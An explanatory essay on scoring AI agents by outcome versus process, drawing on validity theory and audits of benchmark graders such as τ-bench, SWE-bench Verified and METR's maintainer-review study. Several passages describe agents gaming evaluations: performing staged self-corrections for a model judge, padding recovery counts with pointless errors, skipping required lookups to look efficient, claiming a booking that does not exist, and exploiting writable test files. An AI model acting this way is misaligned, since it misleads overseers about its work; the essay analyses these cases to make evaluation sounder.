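# Scoring how an AI agent works versus whether it succeeds: validity, subjectivity and comparability

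## Outcome scores and process scores for an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as editing a file or issuing a refund. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, keeps the memory and calls the model again after each step. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

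Researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Most benchmarks score whether the agent completed the task. A growing number also score how the agent worked, including how it communicated, how much effort it spent, whether it recovered from its mistakes and whether it followed the rules. These two kinds of score can differ widely for the same customer-service conversation.

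### A refused cancellation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of shop and airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. One airline rule forbids cancelling a basic economy booking once it is 24 hours old. In the run shown in the paper, the booking is 21 hours old and the agent may cancel it. If the booking had been made three days earlier, the agent would have to refuse. The illustration that follows uses this earlier date and assumes that no other rule allows the cancellation.

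The customer gives a user ID and asks whether the agent can cancel a flight to Los Angeles. The agent looks up the customer's profile, which lists three reservations. It opens two wrong ones before the right one, a basic economy booking made four days ago. It replies that it can't cancel. The customer asks why not, and whether the flight can be moved to another date instead. The agent explains the 24-hour rule but overlooks the question about the date. The customer says goodbye.

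The trajectory is the full record of the run: the messages, the four tool calls, the results the tools returned and any changes the agent made. Some authors call it a "transcript" or "trace". *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) also includes costs and the constraints in force. The outcome is narrower. Anthropic notes that an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and the outcome depends on the database.

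An outcome grader is whatever turns a finished run into a verdict of success or failure. The one in τ-bench takes in very little of the trajectory. It checks whether the final database is identical to the one the task's author specified, and whether the agent's replies contain certain facts, if the author listed any. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

r = r_action × r_output

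For the refused cancellation, the agent was right to change nothing, so the required final database is the same as the starting one. With no facts listed, the run passes. A run would also pass if the agent opened forty reservations first, refused rudely, or gave no reason. It would fail if the agent cancelled the booking, because the database would differ.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful episode. Their example is an agent that processes a return without first getting the explicit confirmation that the shop's policy requires, which leaves the database in the same state as if it had gotten confirmation.

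### Tests, required states and verdicts

Outcome graders come in three main forms.

Software tasks are well suited to tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, scores the agent's final code regardless of how the agent wrote it. The grader runs the project's test suite on the code, and the agent passes only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass.

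When a task changes records rather than code, the grader can compare the final state with a required one, as τ-bench does. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instruction so that only one final database could be correct, and ran every shop task more than forty times with one agent to find the ambiguous ones. Under this method, a good solution that nobody foresaw counts as a failure. Anthropic reports such a case from τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, where its Opus 4.5 model was marked as failing a task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. A looser variant checks one condition instead of the whole database, such as whether the customer's phone has a connection again.

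For work such as a research report, which has no single correct final state to compare it with, the remaining option is a judge, either a person or a language model prompted to read the work and score it (a model judge). The score then depends on how the judge interprets the instructions, and Anthropic warns that experts may disagree on whether a report is comprehensive.

"Success" can cover more than the final state. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists five criteria from which a task's author may choose. Two check only the final state of the world, and a third checks the agent's messages for required information. The other two cover the course of the run. One checks whether each tool call in the reference solution occurs somewhere in the trajectory, and the other checks whether a statement such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" is true of the conversation.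 The telecom tasks use only state conditions. In the airline and retail tasks, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a pass requires the database to match and the agent to convey all the essential information to the user. Pass rates on those tasks therefore partly measure communication, even though they are reported as task success.

### Four families of process metric

A process metric scores some property of the trajectory other than its final result. Most process metrics in use fall into four families. The table gives one or two simple measures for each family, with their values for the refused cancellation.

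| Family | Simple measure | Value for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Questions answered ÷ questions asked | 2/3 |
| | Number of customer messages needed | 3 |
| Efficiency | Length of shortest known path ÷ length of agent's path | 2/4 |
| Recovery | Deviations from which the agent returned ÷ all deviations | 1/1 |
| Constraint adherence | Runs without a forbidden action ÷ all runs | 1/1 |

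On communication, the customer asked three things and got two answers. The number of customer messages separately measures how much work the agent left to the customer. That count needs care when the customer is simulated, because a simulated customer that loses track of the conversation will add messages through no fault of the agent. Barres and colleagues put the simulated customer's error rate at 40% in the older retail tasks (12% critical errors) and 16% in their telecom tasks (6% critical errors). They also isolated communication without scoring any messages, by running telecom tasks once with the agent controlling every tool and once with the agent having to talk a customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode. Success fell by around 20% in the second condition. Success is an outcome measure, but the difference between the conditions reflects the burden of coordinating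 with someone else.

**Efficiency.** The shortest known path here is two tool calls, one for the profile and one for the right reservation. The agent made four, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5. An agent that matches the known path scores 1, and the score approaches 0 as the number of extra calls grows. The score can also exceed 1 if an agent finds a shorter path than the known one. If this agent had asked the customer for the reservation number, it would have needed only one call and scored 2 until somebody corrected the reference path. That shortcut requires an extra message from the customer, so a more efficient run can score worse on communication. The same two runs can also rank differently depending on whether efficiency is measured in tool calls, tokens, seconds or dollars.

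In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) calculate a **recovery rate** for agents that operate phone apps. They map each app, with screens as points and actions as the links between them, and mark the part of the map that leads to the task's goal. They label each step of a run as on path, stagnation (nothing meaningful changed), deviation or recovery. A deviation episode begins when the agent leaves the marked region, and it counts as recovered if the agent gets back. The recovery rate is the share of deviation episodes that are recovered, pooled across tasks.

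This calculation excludes runs with no deviation, so an agent that never strays has no recovery score. An agent that strays constantly can still have an excellent one, which is why Zhang and colleagues report the rate of deviation separately. They also offer a version that rewards speed, in which each recovered episode earns 1 divided by the number of steps from the first wrong step to the return, and an unrecovered one earns 0. In the cancellation run, the agent opened two wrong reservations in a row before the right one. If that counts as a deviation, the agent gets full credit on the plain measure and 1/2 on the speed version. But someone could fairly call it ordinary searching, because the list had three reservations and the customer had given no reservation number.

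**Constraint adherence.** A single run is scored yes or no for whether the agent kept to the constraints. If four of fifty runs contain a forbidden action, the share that adhere is 46/50, or 0.92. A run with one trivial breach counts the same as a run with ten grave ones. This family overlaps with the outcome when a breach changes the final state, as a forbidden cancellation would. The missing confirmation that worried Yao and colleagues doesn't change the final state, so only a check on the trajectory can find it.

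### What a program can count and what needs a judge

A short program can compute some of these numbers from the logs. It can count customer messages, tool calls and tokens, measure elapsed time, and check whether the cancellation tool ran on a booking more than a day old. Given a reference path, it can also calculate efficiency by counting.

Other measures need a person or a model to interpret the conversation, for example to judge whether the tone was right, whether the explanation made sense, or whether "I suppose so" amounted to explicit confirmation. A benchmark designer can sometimes replace such a judgment with a rule. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to know how much money two options would save, and the grader checks whether the agent's replies contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". This rule gives the same result every time, but it would fail an agent that wrote "about 54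 dollars" and pass one that included both figures in a muddled answer.

Recovery scores can combine counting with judgment. The score is one count of episodes divided by another, but in the work of Zhang and colleagues, the counts depend on labels from a model that studies video clips of each step. Human experts checked a 10% sample of the labels. The result is therefore not a log count, even though it has four decimal places.

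Anthropic describes the trade-offs between three kinds of grader. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can fail valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model judges can handle open-ended work, but their scores can vary between readings and need calibration against people. Human graders are the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic's example of a refund for a frustrated customer combines several checks. The ticket must be closed and the refund processed, the conversation may last at most ten turns, the agent must have called the identity-check tool, and a model judge decides whether the agent showed empathy. Although turns are easy to count, someone had to choose the limit of ten.

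### Validity, reliability and the dispute

Arguments over these scores borrow three terms from psychological testing.

Face validity is the degree to which a measure seems, to the people who use it, to measure what it claims to. Comparing the final database with the required one has high face validity because the customer wanted something done, policy either allowed it or didn't, and the final database shows the result.

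Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended property. An airline that wanted to use the pass rate as a measure of "handles cancellations well" might have experienced supervisors review a few hundred conversations and check whether the ones that passed were the ones the supervisors considered well handled. This comparison is needed because a measure can do better or worse on it than its appearance suggests.

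Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when the same run is scored again or by different raters. Studies of raters often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity. For example, counting the words in an agent's replies gives the same result every time, but the count is a poor measure of how well the agent communicates.

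The literature on agents also uses "reliability" to mean the consistency of the agent. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of passing the same task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. Even a flawless grader could record this inconsistency, because it comes from the agent.

Xuan and colleagues want benchmarks to report outcome, process and risk separately. They are answering the view that final task success is the only robust metric. On that view, success has the clearest face validity, while scores for communication, efficiency or recovery depend on contestable assumptions about good work, make agents harder to compare and make somebody's preferences look objective. Xuan and colleagues reply that every metric involves choices, and that scoring success alone assumes all successful runs are equivalent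 for the purpose at hand. *AI Agent Systems*, Xu's (2026) survey of the field, similarly calls for reporting cost, delay and safety violations beside the success rate.

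## Conceptual arguments: face validity, values and what a score claims

### The objection and the reply

Critics argue, as Xuan and colleagues report in an appendix, that task success has clearer face validity than any process metric. They also argue that process scores can make benchmarks harder to compare and can make normative choices look like objective measurements.

Xuan and colleagues concede that the danger is real, but they answer that every metric involves choices and that the problem is hiding them. Reporting only success is also a choice, because it counts every run that reaches the goal equally, including unsafe, brittle, manipulative and wasteful ones. In one of their examples, a coding agent passes the tests with a brittle patch that nobody could review, while another isolates the fault, leaves the interfaces unchanged and recovers from failing tests. A grader that only runs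 the tests gives both agents the same score, so anyone who relies on it assumes that the two runs are equivalent for their purpose.

This reply shows that outcome scores aren't neutral, but not that process scores are as well founded, because two metrics can both involve choices without those choices being equally doubtful. Recording a patient's weight in kilograms and rating their "vitality" on a ten-point scale both require a doctor to choose a scale, but choosing kilograms gives no reason to distrust the weight.

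Whether successful runs can be treated as equivalent also depends on what someone uses the score to claim. If a company says only that its agent closed 80% of refund tickets, any two runs that closed their tickets are equivalent by definition, and the assumption is harmless. It becomes a problem when someone reads the 80% as evidence that the agent handles refunds well or needs no supervision. Xuan and colleagues accept this. They call task success indispensable for claims about completion, and ask for trajectory scores only for claims about something else, such as safety or recovery. So the reply that "every metric involves choices" is narrower than it sounds. It is an objection to drawing broad conclusions from a success rate, and a critic who draws only narrow ones could accept all of it.

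Their advice is to tie process measures, where possible, to things an outsider can check, such as state changes, action counts, failed tool calls and rollbacks. That would make many scores more reliable. But the same list includes "communication failures", which logs do not record as such, and making a metric checkable addresses only part of what critics mean when they call it subjective.

### Three charges in one word

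"Subjective" can mean that raters disagree, that the standard embeds somebody's values, or that scores from different agents can't be compared. A metric can have any one of these problems without the other two.

The number of tool calls is a perfectly reliable measure, because any program that counts the calls in the refused cancellation described earlier will get four. But treating fewer calls as better is a value judgement, and the log can't settle whether it is right. A company that pays for each call may want fewer of them. A supervisor may prefer an agent that checks a booking a second time before cancelling it, since an extra lookup costs little compared with losing a customer over a wrong cancellation.

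The τ-bench shop's rule about explicit confirmation has the opposite problem. Two careful raters could disagree about whether a grudging "I suppose so" counts as explicit confirmation, even though the shop is entitled to make the rule and raters who apply it aren't relying on their own ideas of good service.

Raters can easily agree on elapsed time, and few customers want to wait longer for the same result. But the time also depends on how busy the model provider's servers were and whether the scaffold runs tool calls in parallel, so a difference between two agents' times may have little to do with the agents.

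The charges need different evidence. Researchers can measure disagreement between raters by having several people score the same runs, and test comparability by changing the scaffold or the environment and checking whether the scores keep their meaning. Neither kind of study can show that the standard itself is good. Ten raters with the same call-centre training may agree closely that the agent should have apologised twice, but their agreement would mostly reflect that training.

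*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that if a simulated customer behaves unlike a real one, raters who agree about the conversation are agreeing about a distorted input. The paper also notes that three of the four agent benchmarks it examines score runs with a single deterministic rule. With no second rater, agreement between raters is undefined, which is partly why outcome scores are not criticized for rater disagreement. Rerunning a database comparison shows that the rule gives the same verdict every time. It cannot show that another competent grader would reach that verdict, although people tend to credit the comparison with this too.

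### What face validity is worth

The case for task success may rest on face validity, a term that test designers have disputed since at least the 1940s. In the language-testing newsletter *Shiken*, Newfields quotes Mosier's 1947 complaint that the concept is dangerous because it is "glib and comforting". Newfields concludes that face validity is cosmetic and matters more to people who market tests than to people who develop them.

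The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by three American professional associations, did not endorse face validity in its 1974 or 1985 edition. *Face Validity* (Popham, 1990), a chapter on tests for schoolteachers, explains why. The 1985 edition calls for evidence about a test's content, its relation to outside criteria and the construct it is meant to measure. A test's appearance has no necessary connection with whether people can draw sound conclusions from its scores.

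*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the paper that set out the idea of construct validity, gives the classic example of a measure that works even though it looks irrelevant. A column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness, but its expansion tracks how warm things feel, and observers agree on the readings. Using a thermometer also makes other regularities clearer, such as the nearly constant melting point across samples of the same material. The kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why the mercury expands. People first judged the thermometer by their own sense of temperature, but they came to trust it over that sense.

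A process metric that looks unpromising could prove valid in the same way. For example, the number of times an agent reopens the same file might turn out to track confusion, even though it doesn't look like a measure of it. Only experiments can show whether such counts have incremental validity, meaning that they predict something the success rate doesn't.

Face validity has had defenders. Nevo's *Face Validity Revisited* (1985) proposed a definition with four facets and presented data suggesting that researchers can measure face validity itself validly and reliably. If so, "task success has clearer face validity" is an empirical claim, and the answer may depend on who is asked. A customer, a compliance officer and an airline's finance director might disagree about whether a matching database captures good service. Popham treats face validity as the perceived legitimacy of a test, which makes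 it political rather than psychometric. Legislators who pay for a teacher test would be dismayed if it consisted of ink-blots, even if it predicted teaching performance well. Benchmarks need acceptance too, so a developer has a good practical reason to report a score that customers understand without explanation, but this doesn't settle what anyone may conclude from the score.

Measurement specialists now treat plausibility as one of several considerations. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to model judges, counts it as one of seven components of construct validity. Plausibility is the easiest of the seven to satisfy. The others include whether a measure covers all relevant aspects of the construct, agrees with other measures of it, predicts related properties, and supports known hypotheses about it.

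### Reports and interpretations

Outcome scoring has a better argument than face validity. Cronbach and Meehl say that a researcher must investigate construct validity when no available criterion or body of content is accepted as fully adequate to define the quality being measured. They set work samples somewhat apart, because the behaviour tested may be an end in itself. For example, an airline that wants cancellations processed according to its policy can test an agent without a theory of an underlying trait, provided the test requests represent its real traffic and the grader recognises the right result. Qualities such as "communicates well" and "recovers gracefully" can't be read directly from a database, so scoring them requires more evidence of validity, even though all metrics involve choices.

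The advantage lasts only as long as the claim stays close to the sample. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That figure and a description of the study fully describe how well X predicts sweating, and there is no interpretation to dispute yet. Once a psychologist says that X measures "anxiety proneness", someone could reply that it measures academic ambition instead, so the psychologist needs more evidence. In their example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and close to zero with social class and vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they count against the ambition theory.

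For agent scores, "passed 61% of these retail tasks" is likewise a report, while "is a capable service agent" is an interpretation of the same number and needs outside evidence. For process scores, "made four tool calls" is a report that needs no more defence than the pass rate, while "works inefficiently" is an interpretation. Whether a score needs construct validation therefore depends on what people use it to claim, not on whether it measures process or outcome.

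Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, builds his account on this point. He argues that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and the actions people base on that meaning, not to the test itself. Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* turns this idea into a procedure in which the evaluator sets out the reasoning from the score to the conclusion and then evaluates it. A manager who concludes from an 80% pass rate that an agent is ready for customers assumes that the grader recognised correct results, that the tasks resemble real tickets, that the simulated customers behaved like real ones, and that the successful runs were acceptable in every other way that matters. Only the last of these is the equivalence assumption that Xuan and colleagues attack. Process scores can help with that assumption, but they don't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

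Messick names two ways a score can miss its construct. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment is too narrow and leaves out something important. In construct-irrelevant variance, something extraneous affects the score, as when difficult prose in a history test lowers the scores of weak readers who know the history. Messick holds that both threats are present in all assessments. A pass rate offered as a measure of good service is exposed to the first, since it ignores how the agent treated the customer. A model judge's rating of communication is exposed to the second, since it may rise merely because the agent writes longer replies. Much of this dispute consists of each side criticizing the typical weakness of the other's measure.

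What counts as extraneous depends on the construct. Messick gives the example of skill at communicating mathematical ideas, which may be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge. The skill does belong in a test of "mathematical power", because the American council of mathematics teachers defined that term to include communication. Likewise, an agent's tact is part of what a customer service measure should capture, but it is noise when measuring whether the agent can process refunds. Two people who disagree about whether to score tact may have different constructs in mind, and data about tact won't resolve that.

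When advocates of outcome scoring say that success directly measures what matters, with no inference required, they are making a claim that has to be checked. Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, examined similar language in education, where reformers were promoting "authentic" and "direct" assessment. He treats both words as promises, "authentic" that the assessment leaves out nothing important and "direct" that it adds nothing extraneous. Either promise may hold, but confirming that for agents requires auditing the graders.

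### Values inside the definition

Better measurement can't answer the charge that process scores embed values. Alexandrova, a philosopher of science who studies research on well-being, describes the problem in LSE's *Value-Added Science*. She recalls that philosophers had already identified several roles for values in science. Values can decide between theories when the facts don't, set how much evidence scientists demand before accepting a hypothesis, and direct research toward topics that affect many people. Her case was different, because in research on well-being the definition of the thing being studied includes a value judgment. To test whether long commutes lower well-being, a researcher must first take a position on what it means for a life to go well.

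In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls such statements mixed claims, meaning empirical generalisations about something whose definition relies on a normative standard. "This training method makes agents communicate better" and "this agent is more efficient" both have that form, and she counts efficiency among the terms that are value-laden in this way.

Alexandrova argues against purging mixed claims from science and for working out principles for their legitimate use. The case for keeping them is at least as strong for agents. If a report published only counts and left the value judgments to readers, an operator choosing between two agents would have to guess from a table of call counts which one wastes less of the customers' time. Ranking the agents by those counts would also bring back a value judgment, because it treats a higher or lower count as better.

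"Success" can be a mixed claim too. The agent that found the loophole in τ²-bench's airline policy succeeded or failed depending on whose interests it ought to serve. That is a normative question, and it arises before anyone scores the process. In most cases, though, the reservation either exists or doesn't, and the customer and the airline would agree on which they wanted. A success verdict and a rating of empathy both depend on a standard, but critics are right that the standard for success tends to be less disputed.

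Alexandrova proposes three rules for mixed claims: bring out the value presuppositions in the methods and measures, check whether disagreement about them would change the result, and consult the people concerned. The check for disagreement is easy to apply to agents. In the refused cancellation, the agent made 4 tool calls and the customer sent 3 messages. Had the agent asked for the reservation number, it would have needed 1 call, but the customer would have sent 4 messages. Let *w* be the number of tool calls that one customer message is worth. The total costs are then:

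agent searches: 4 + 3*w*

agent asks: 1 + 4*w*

Asking is better if *w* is below 3, and searching is better if it is above 3. Anyone who ranks these two runs is taking a position on *w*, even if they don't state it. A third run with 1 call and 3 messages beats both at every positive value of *w*, so people who disagree about how much a customer's time is worth can still agree that this run is the best of the three. Benchmark authors can check which rankings of agents hold regardless of how a customer's time is valued and which don't.

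In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) similarly argue that the long debate over how to define fairness in algorithms is about different understandings of fairness, even though it looks like a dispute about formulas. Choosing whether to count calls, tokens or customer messages is partly a choice about whose effort matters, though it also looks technical.

In The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova says that the legitimacy of well-being research depends on making value judgements openly, involving the relevant parties and attending to conflicts between values, rather than on getting well-being "right". This asks for more than the disclosure that Xuan and colleagues emphasise. A designer could set a limit of ten turns per conversation and publish it without consulting anyone. Disclosure lets readers discount a standard they reject, but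 it gives them no reason to accept it.

Messick would apply the same scrutiny to the critics. He writes that validity, reliability, comparability and fairness are social values as well as measurement principles, and he warns of "the tyranny of unexposed and unexamined values" in interpreting scores. Someone who drops a communication score because it makes agents harder to compare is treating comparability as more important than coverage. That choice may be sensible for a public leaderboard but foolish for a company choosing an agent to answer its phones.

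### Solutions that nobody foresaw

The most practical argument for scoring results is that agents can succeed in ways the evaluation's designers didn't anticipate. Anthropic describes a common instinct among those designers to check that the agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. Its engineers found this too rigid because agents regularly find other valid approaches, and they advise that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives developers similar advice for complex tasks, where a model may take an unexpected but entirely correct path. Anthropic offers its advice as a lesson from practice and doesn't say how often checking for a fixed path would fail good work.

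A grader can make two kinds of error: it can fail acceptable runs or pass unacceptable ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs are acceptable, and that an outcome grader passes those 60 plus 10 in which the agent took an unauthorised shortcut. The designer then adds a requirement that the agent follow the expected sequence of steps. Only 40 runs do, all of them acceptable, so the grader no longer passes the 10 unacceptable runs but now fails 20 acceptable ones. An extra requirement can only shrink the set of runs that pass, so it may remove wrongful passes and create wrongful failures, but it can't add wrongful passes or remove wrongful failures. Requiring a fixed sequence shrinks that set drastically, and it fails more acceptable runs as agents become better at finding their own routes.

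But this argument applies only to metrics that prescribe a route, and most process metrics don't. A rule such as "never issue a refund before verifying identity" excludes the runs that break it and leaves every other route open. If the rule really binds the agent, those runs were never acceptable. Practitioners who recommend grading results also allow for such checks. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund requires a call to the identity-check tool, and its guide says that for conversational agents the quality of the interaction is part of what is being evaluated. Google suggests having a model judge decide whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely", which tests more than the result. Even a good rule can be checked badly, though. A grader that requires one particular identity tool will fail an agent that verified the customer's identity by some other permitted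 means.

Efficiency and recovery scores fall somewhere between checking whether an agent obeyed a rule and checking whether it followed a set route. An agent that finds a shorter path than the reference gets an efficiency score above 1, which looks odd but doesn't penalize the agent. The recovery rate of Zhang and colleagues, however, depends on a map of the screens that lead to the goal, so a shortcut through a screen missing from the map would count as a deviation.

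Outcome graders can be overly specific too. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers. One of its researchers found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Because the scaffold changed at the same time, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the grading. Anthropic also describes tasks from the evaluation organisation METR that told agents to reach a stated threshold while the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

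So the underlying fault is requiring more than the task does. Outcome metrics can have this fault, but process metrics are more likely to. An agent can usually reach each acceptable result by many acceptable routes, so a designer who tries to list the routes will miss more than one who tries to list the results. Scoring outcomes therefore has a real advantage over process metrics that rely on a reference path, but very little over those that only check for a forbidden act.

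### Performing for the judge

Training or tuning agents against process scores may teach them to look conscientious without making them better at the work. Xuan and colleagues discuss this as a separate objection. An agent might produce long plans, staged self-corrections and explanations that a model judge scores highly.

Human examinees have already gamed methods that looked exactly like assessments of teaching. Popham describes an American state that judged teachers for promotion partly on portfolios of their lesson plans, tests and exercises. Outsiders generally found the method convincing. Then the teachers' union pressed officials into publishing the detailed scoring criteria, and applicants assembled their portfolios from union guidelines and models. Many applicants then earned top scores, and nobody could infer from those scores how well a teacher could produce such material. Another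 state sent observers into new teachers' classrooms but scheduled the visits well in advance. Nearly all the teachers gave polished lessons, many of them heavily rehearsed.

Popham accepts that examiners can disclose their criteria beforehand when candidates must write a short composition under supervision, because the candidates still have to apply the criteria to an original piece of writing. The portfolios failed because applicants could meet the criteria without having the skill.

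The reply from Xuan and colleagues follows the same principle. To test recovery, the evaluator should cause a real failure and see whether the agent detects and repairs it, ignoring any remarks the agent makes about being careful. The evaluator should measure efficiency by action costs and redundant calls, and safety by actual violations. Xuan and colleagues also recommend keeping logs that others can replay and auditing runs that look suspiciously efficient.

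This deals with empty talk, but an agent can also game a count. Suppose an agent strays from the path six times and gets back three times, for a recovery rate of 3/6, or 0.5. If it adds six pointless wrong taps and immediately reverses each one, its rate rises to 9/12, or 0.75, even though it is now a worse agent. The evaluator can prevent this by causing failures deliberately and counting only those, because the evaluator then controls how many failures there are and how hard they are to repair. An agent can also cut its call count by skipping a lookup that the policy requires, so rewarding efficiency is safe only when something else checks that the agent followed the policy. Outcome scores can be gamed too, since agents can find shortcuts that satisfy a test without doing the task.

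Communication is the hardest family to protect from pretence, because no induced failure will expose insincere empathy. But a customer may not need sincerity from a refund agent, and a clear and courteous explanation still helps them, whatever the agent was optimising for. Pretence does the most damage when the agent makes statements about its own work. If it writes "I've double-checked the fare", a grader can look in the log for the second lookup, but the log can't be used to check a statement like "I understand how frustrating this must be".

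## Audits of outcome graders: when passing the check is not doing the task

A benchmark reports how often agents pass a check that its author wrote, such as a test suite or a comparison of databases. Readers tend to trust this pass rate as if it were the rate of task success, which critics of process scores say is plainly the thing to measure.

SWE-bench Verified shows how developers come to trust a benchmark. Some tests in the original SWE-bench failed correct fixes, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a "human-validated" set. Developers began quoting the score whenever they released a model, but OpenAI stopped reporting it eighteen months after introducing the set.

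Auditors have since found plenty of false passes, where the work doesn't do the task, and false fails, where it does.

### Ten benchmarks against a checklist

In the broadest audit, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two conditions for trusting a pass rate. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent did the task, so an exam with a wrong answer key lacks it. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. An exam doesn't meet this condition if the answers are posted on the classroom wall.

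The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is based on a study of 17 widely used benchmarks. Applying it to ten of them revealed faults in outcome validity in seven, faults in task validity in seven, and gaps in how results were reported in all ten. The developers of eight of the ten didn't acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

The faults counted above vary widely in how much they distort scores. In WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, loose matching of answers inflated scores by between 1.4 and 5.2 percentage points. In KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics processors, the grader varied the numbers it fed to the code but never the shape or memory layout of the data, which inflated the rate of correct answers by about 31 points. SWE-Lancer, built from freelance programming jobs, gave agents write access to the grader's test files, so an agent could score 100% without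 doing any of the jobs. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, the fault lowered scores instead. Websites used in 13 of its 46 browser tasks had changed since its release, so one leading agent scored 28 points too low on the browser tasks.

The best-known fault is in τ-bench. In the refused cancellation task, an agent that ignored the customer and returned an empty reply would still pass. The database would be unchanged, as the task requires, and the task's author listed no facts to convey, so both of the grader's checks would give 1.

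Impossible requests of this kind make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline set, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. In another 2% of airline tasks, the grader searches the agent's reply for text copied from the database, so an agent that pasted the entire database into its reply would pass those too.

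Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%. That figure is the credit an agent can get for doing nothing, not the error in any real agent's score. Some of the GPT-4o agent's passes on impossible requests may have been proper refusals with a clear explanation. The grader gives silence the same credit, so the score doesn't show how much of the 35% the agent earned.

Repairs have been uneven. Zhu and colleagues worked on CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web software with known vulnerabilities. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database log, but a command can appear there without having run. That mistake alone had inflated scores by 32.5 points. The benchmark's developers have since released an updated version that closes several loopholes. τ²-bench's optional check on the conversation could partly fix the problem of the silent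 agent, because a task's author could use it to require the agent to tell the customer that the booking can't be cancelled. Publishing the silent agent's score beside the others would also help, since readers could see that the baseline is 38%.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares tests written by a project's own developers, which seem a stricter check than an unchanged database, with the judgement of the maintainers who decide which patches to accept. Four active maintainers from three of SWE-bench Verified's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and said whether they would merge each one. METR didn't tell them which patches came from a model.

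The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Since all of these had once been good enough to merge, METR treated 68% as the practical ceiling and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and about 23% would have been merged, or 34% after the adjustment.

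The gap greatly affects claims about how much work an agent can take on. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged success.

Maintainers gave their main reason for rejecting each patch. Some patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so the grader was wrong to pass them, whatever its score is meant to measure. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Passing these misleads people who want to know how much work is left for the maintainers, but not people who only want the bug fixed. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many patches that would earlier have failed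 the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but the last two projects had one reviewer each, so the data can't distinguish a strict reviewer from a strict project. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after comments, and METR says that better prompting might remove many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and current agents are far stronger. METR also found that the merge rate was rising more slowly than the pass rate, but that result disappears when only the best models of their time are compared.

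Expert review is less consistent than a test suite, which gives the same verdict on the same patch nearly every time. These maintainers would have approved only 68% of the patches that their own projects had accepted. Replacing the tests with expert review would therefore give a measure that is closer to what projects want but noisier.

### Tests that fail correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is mostly about the opposite error, where a solution does the task but fails the check. The company took 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them.

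In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In one problem, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before its code is run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that the agent wasn't asked to do. One of these problems came from a patch that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests check all three even though the description given to the agent mentions only one.

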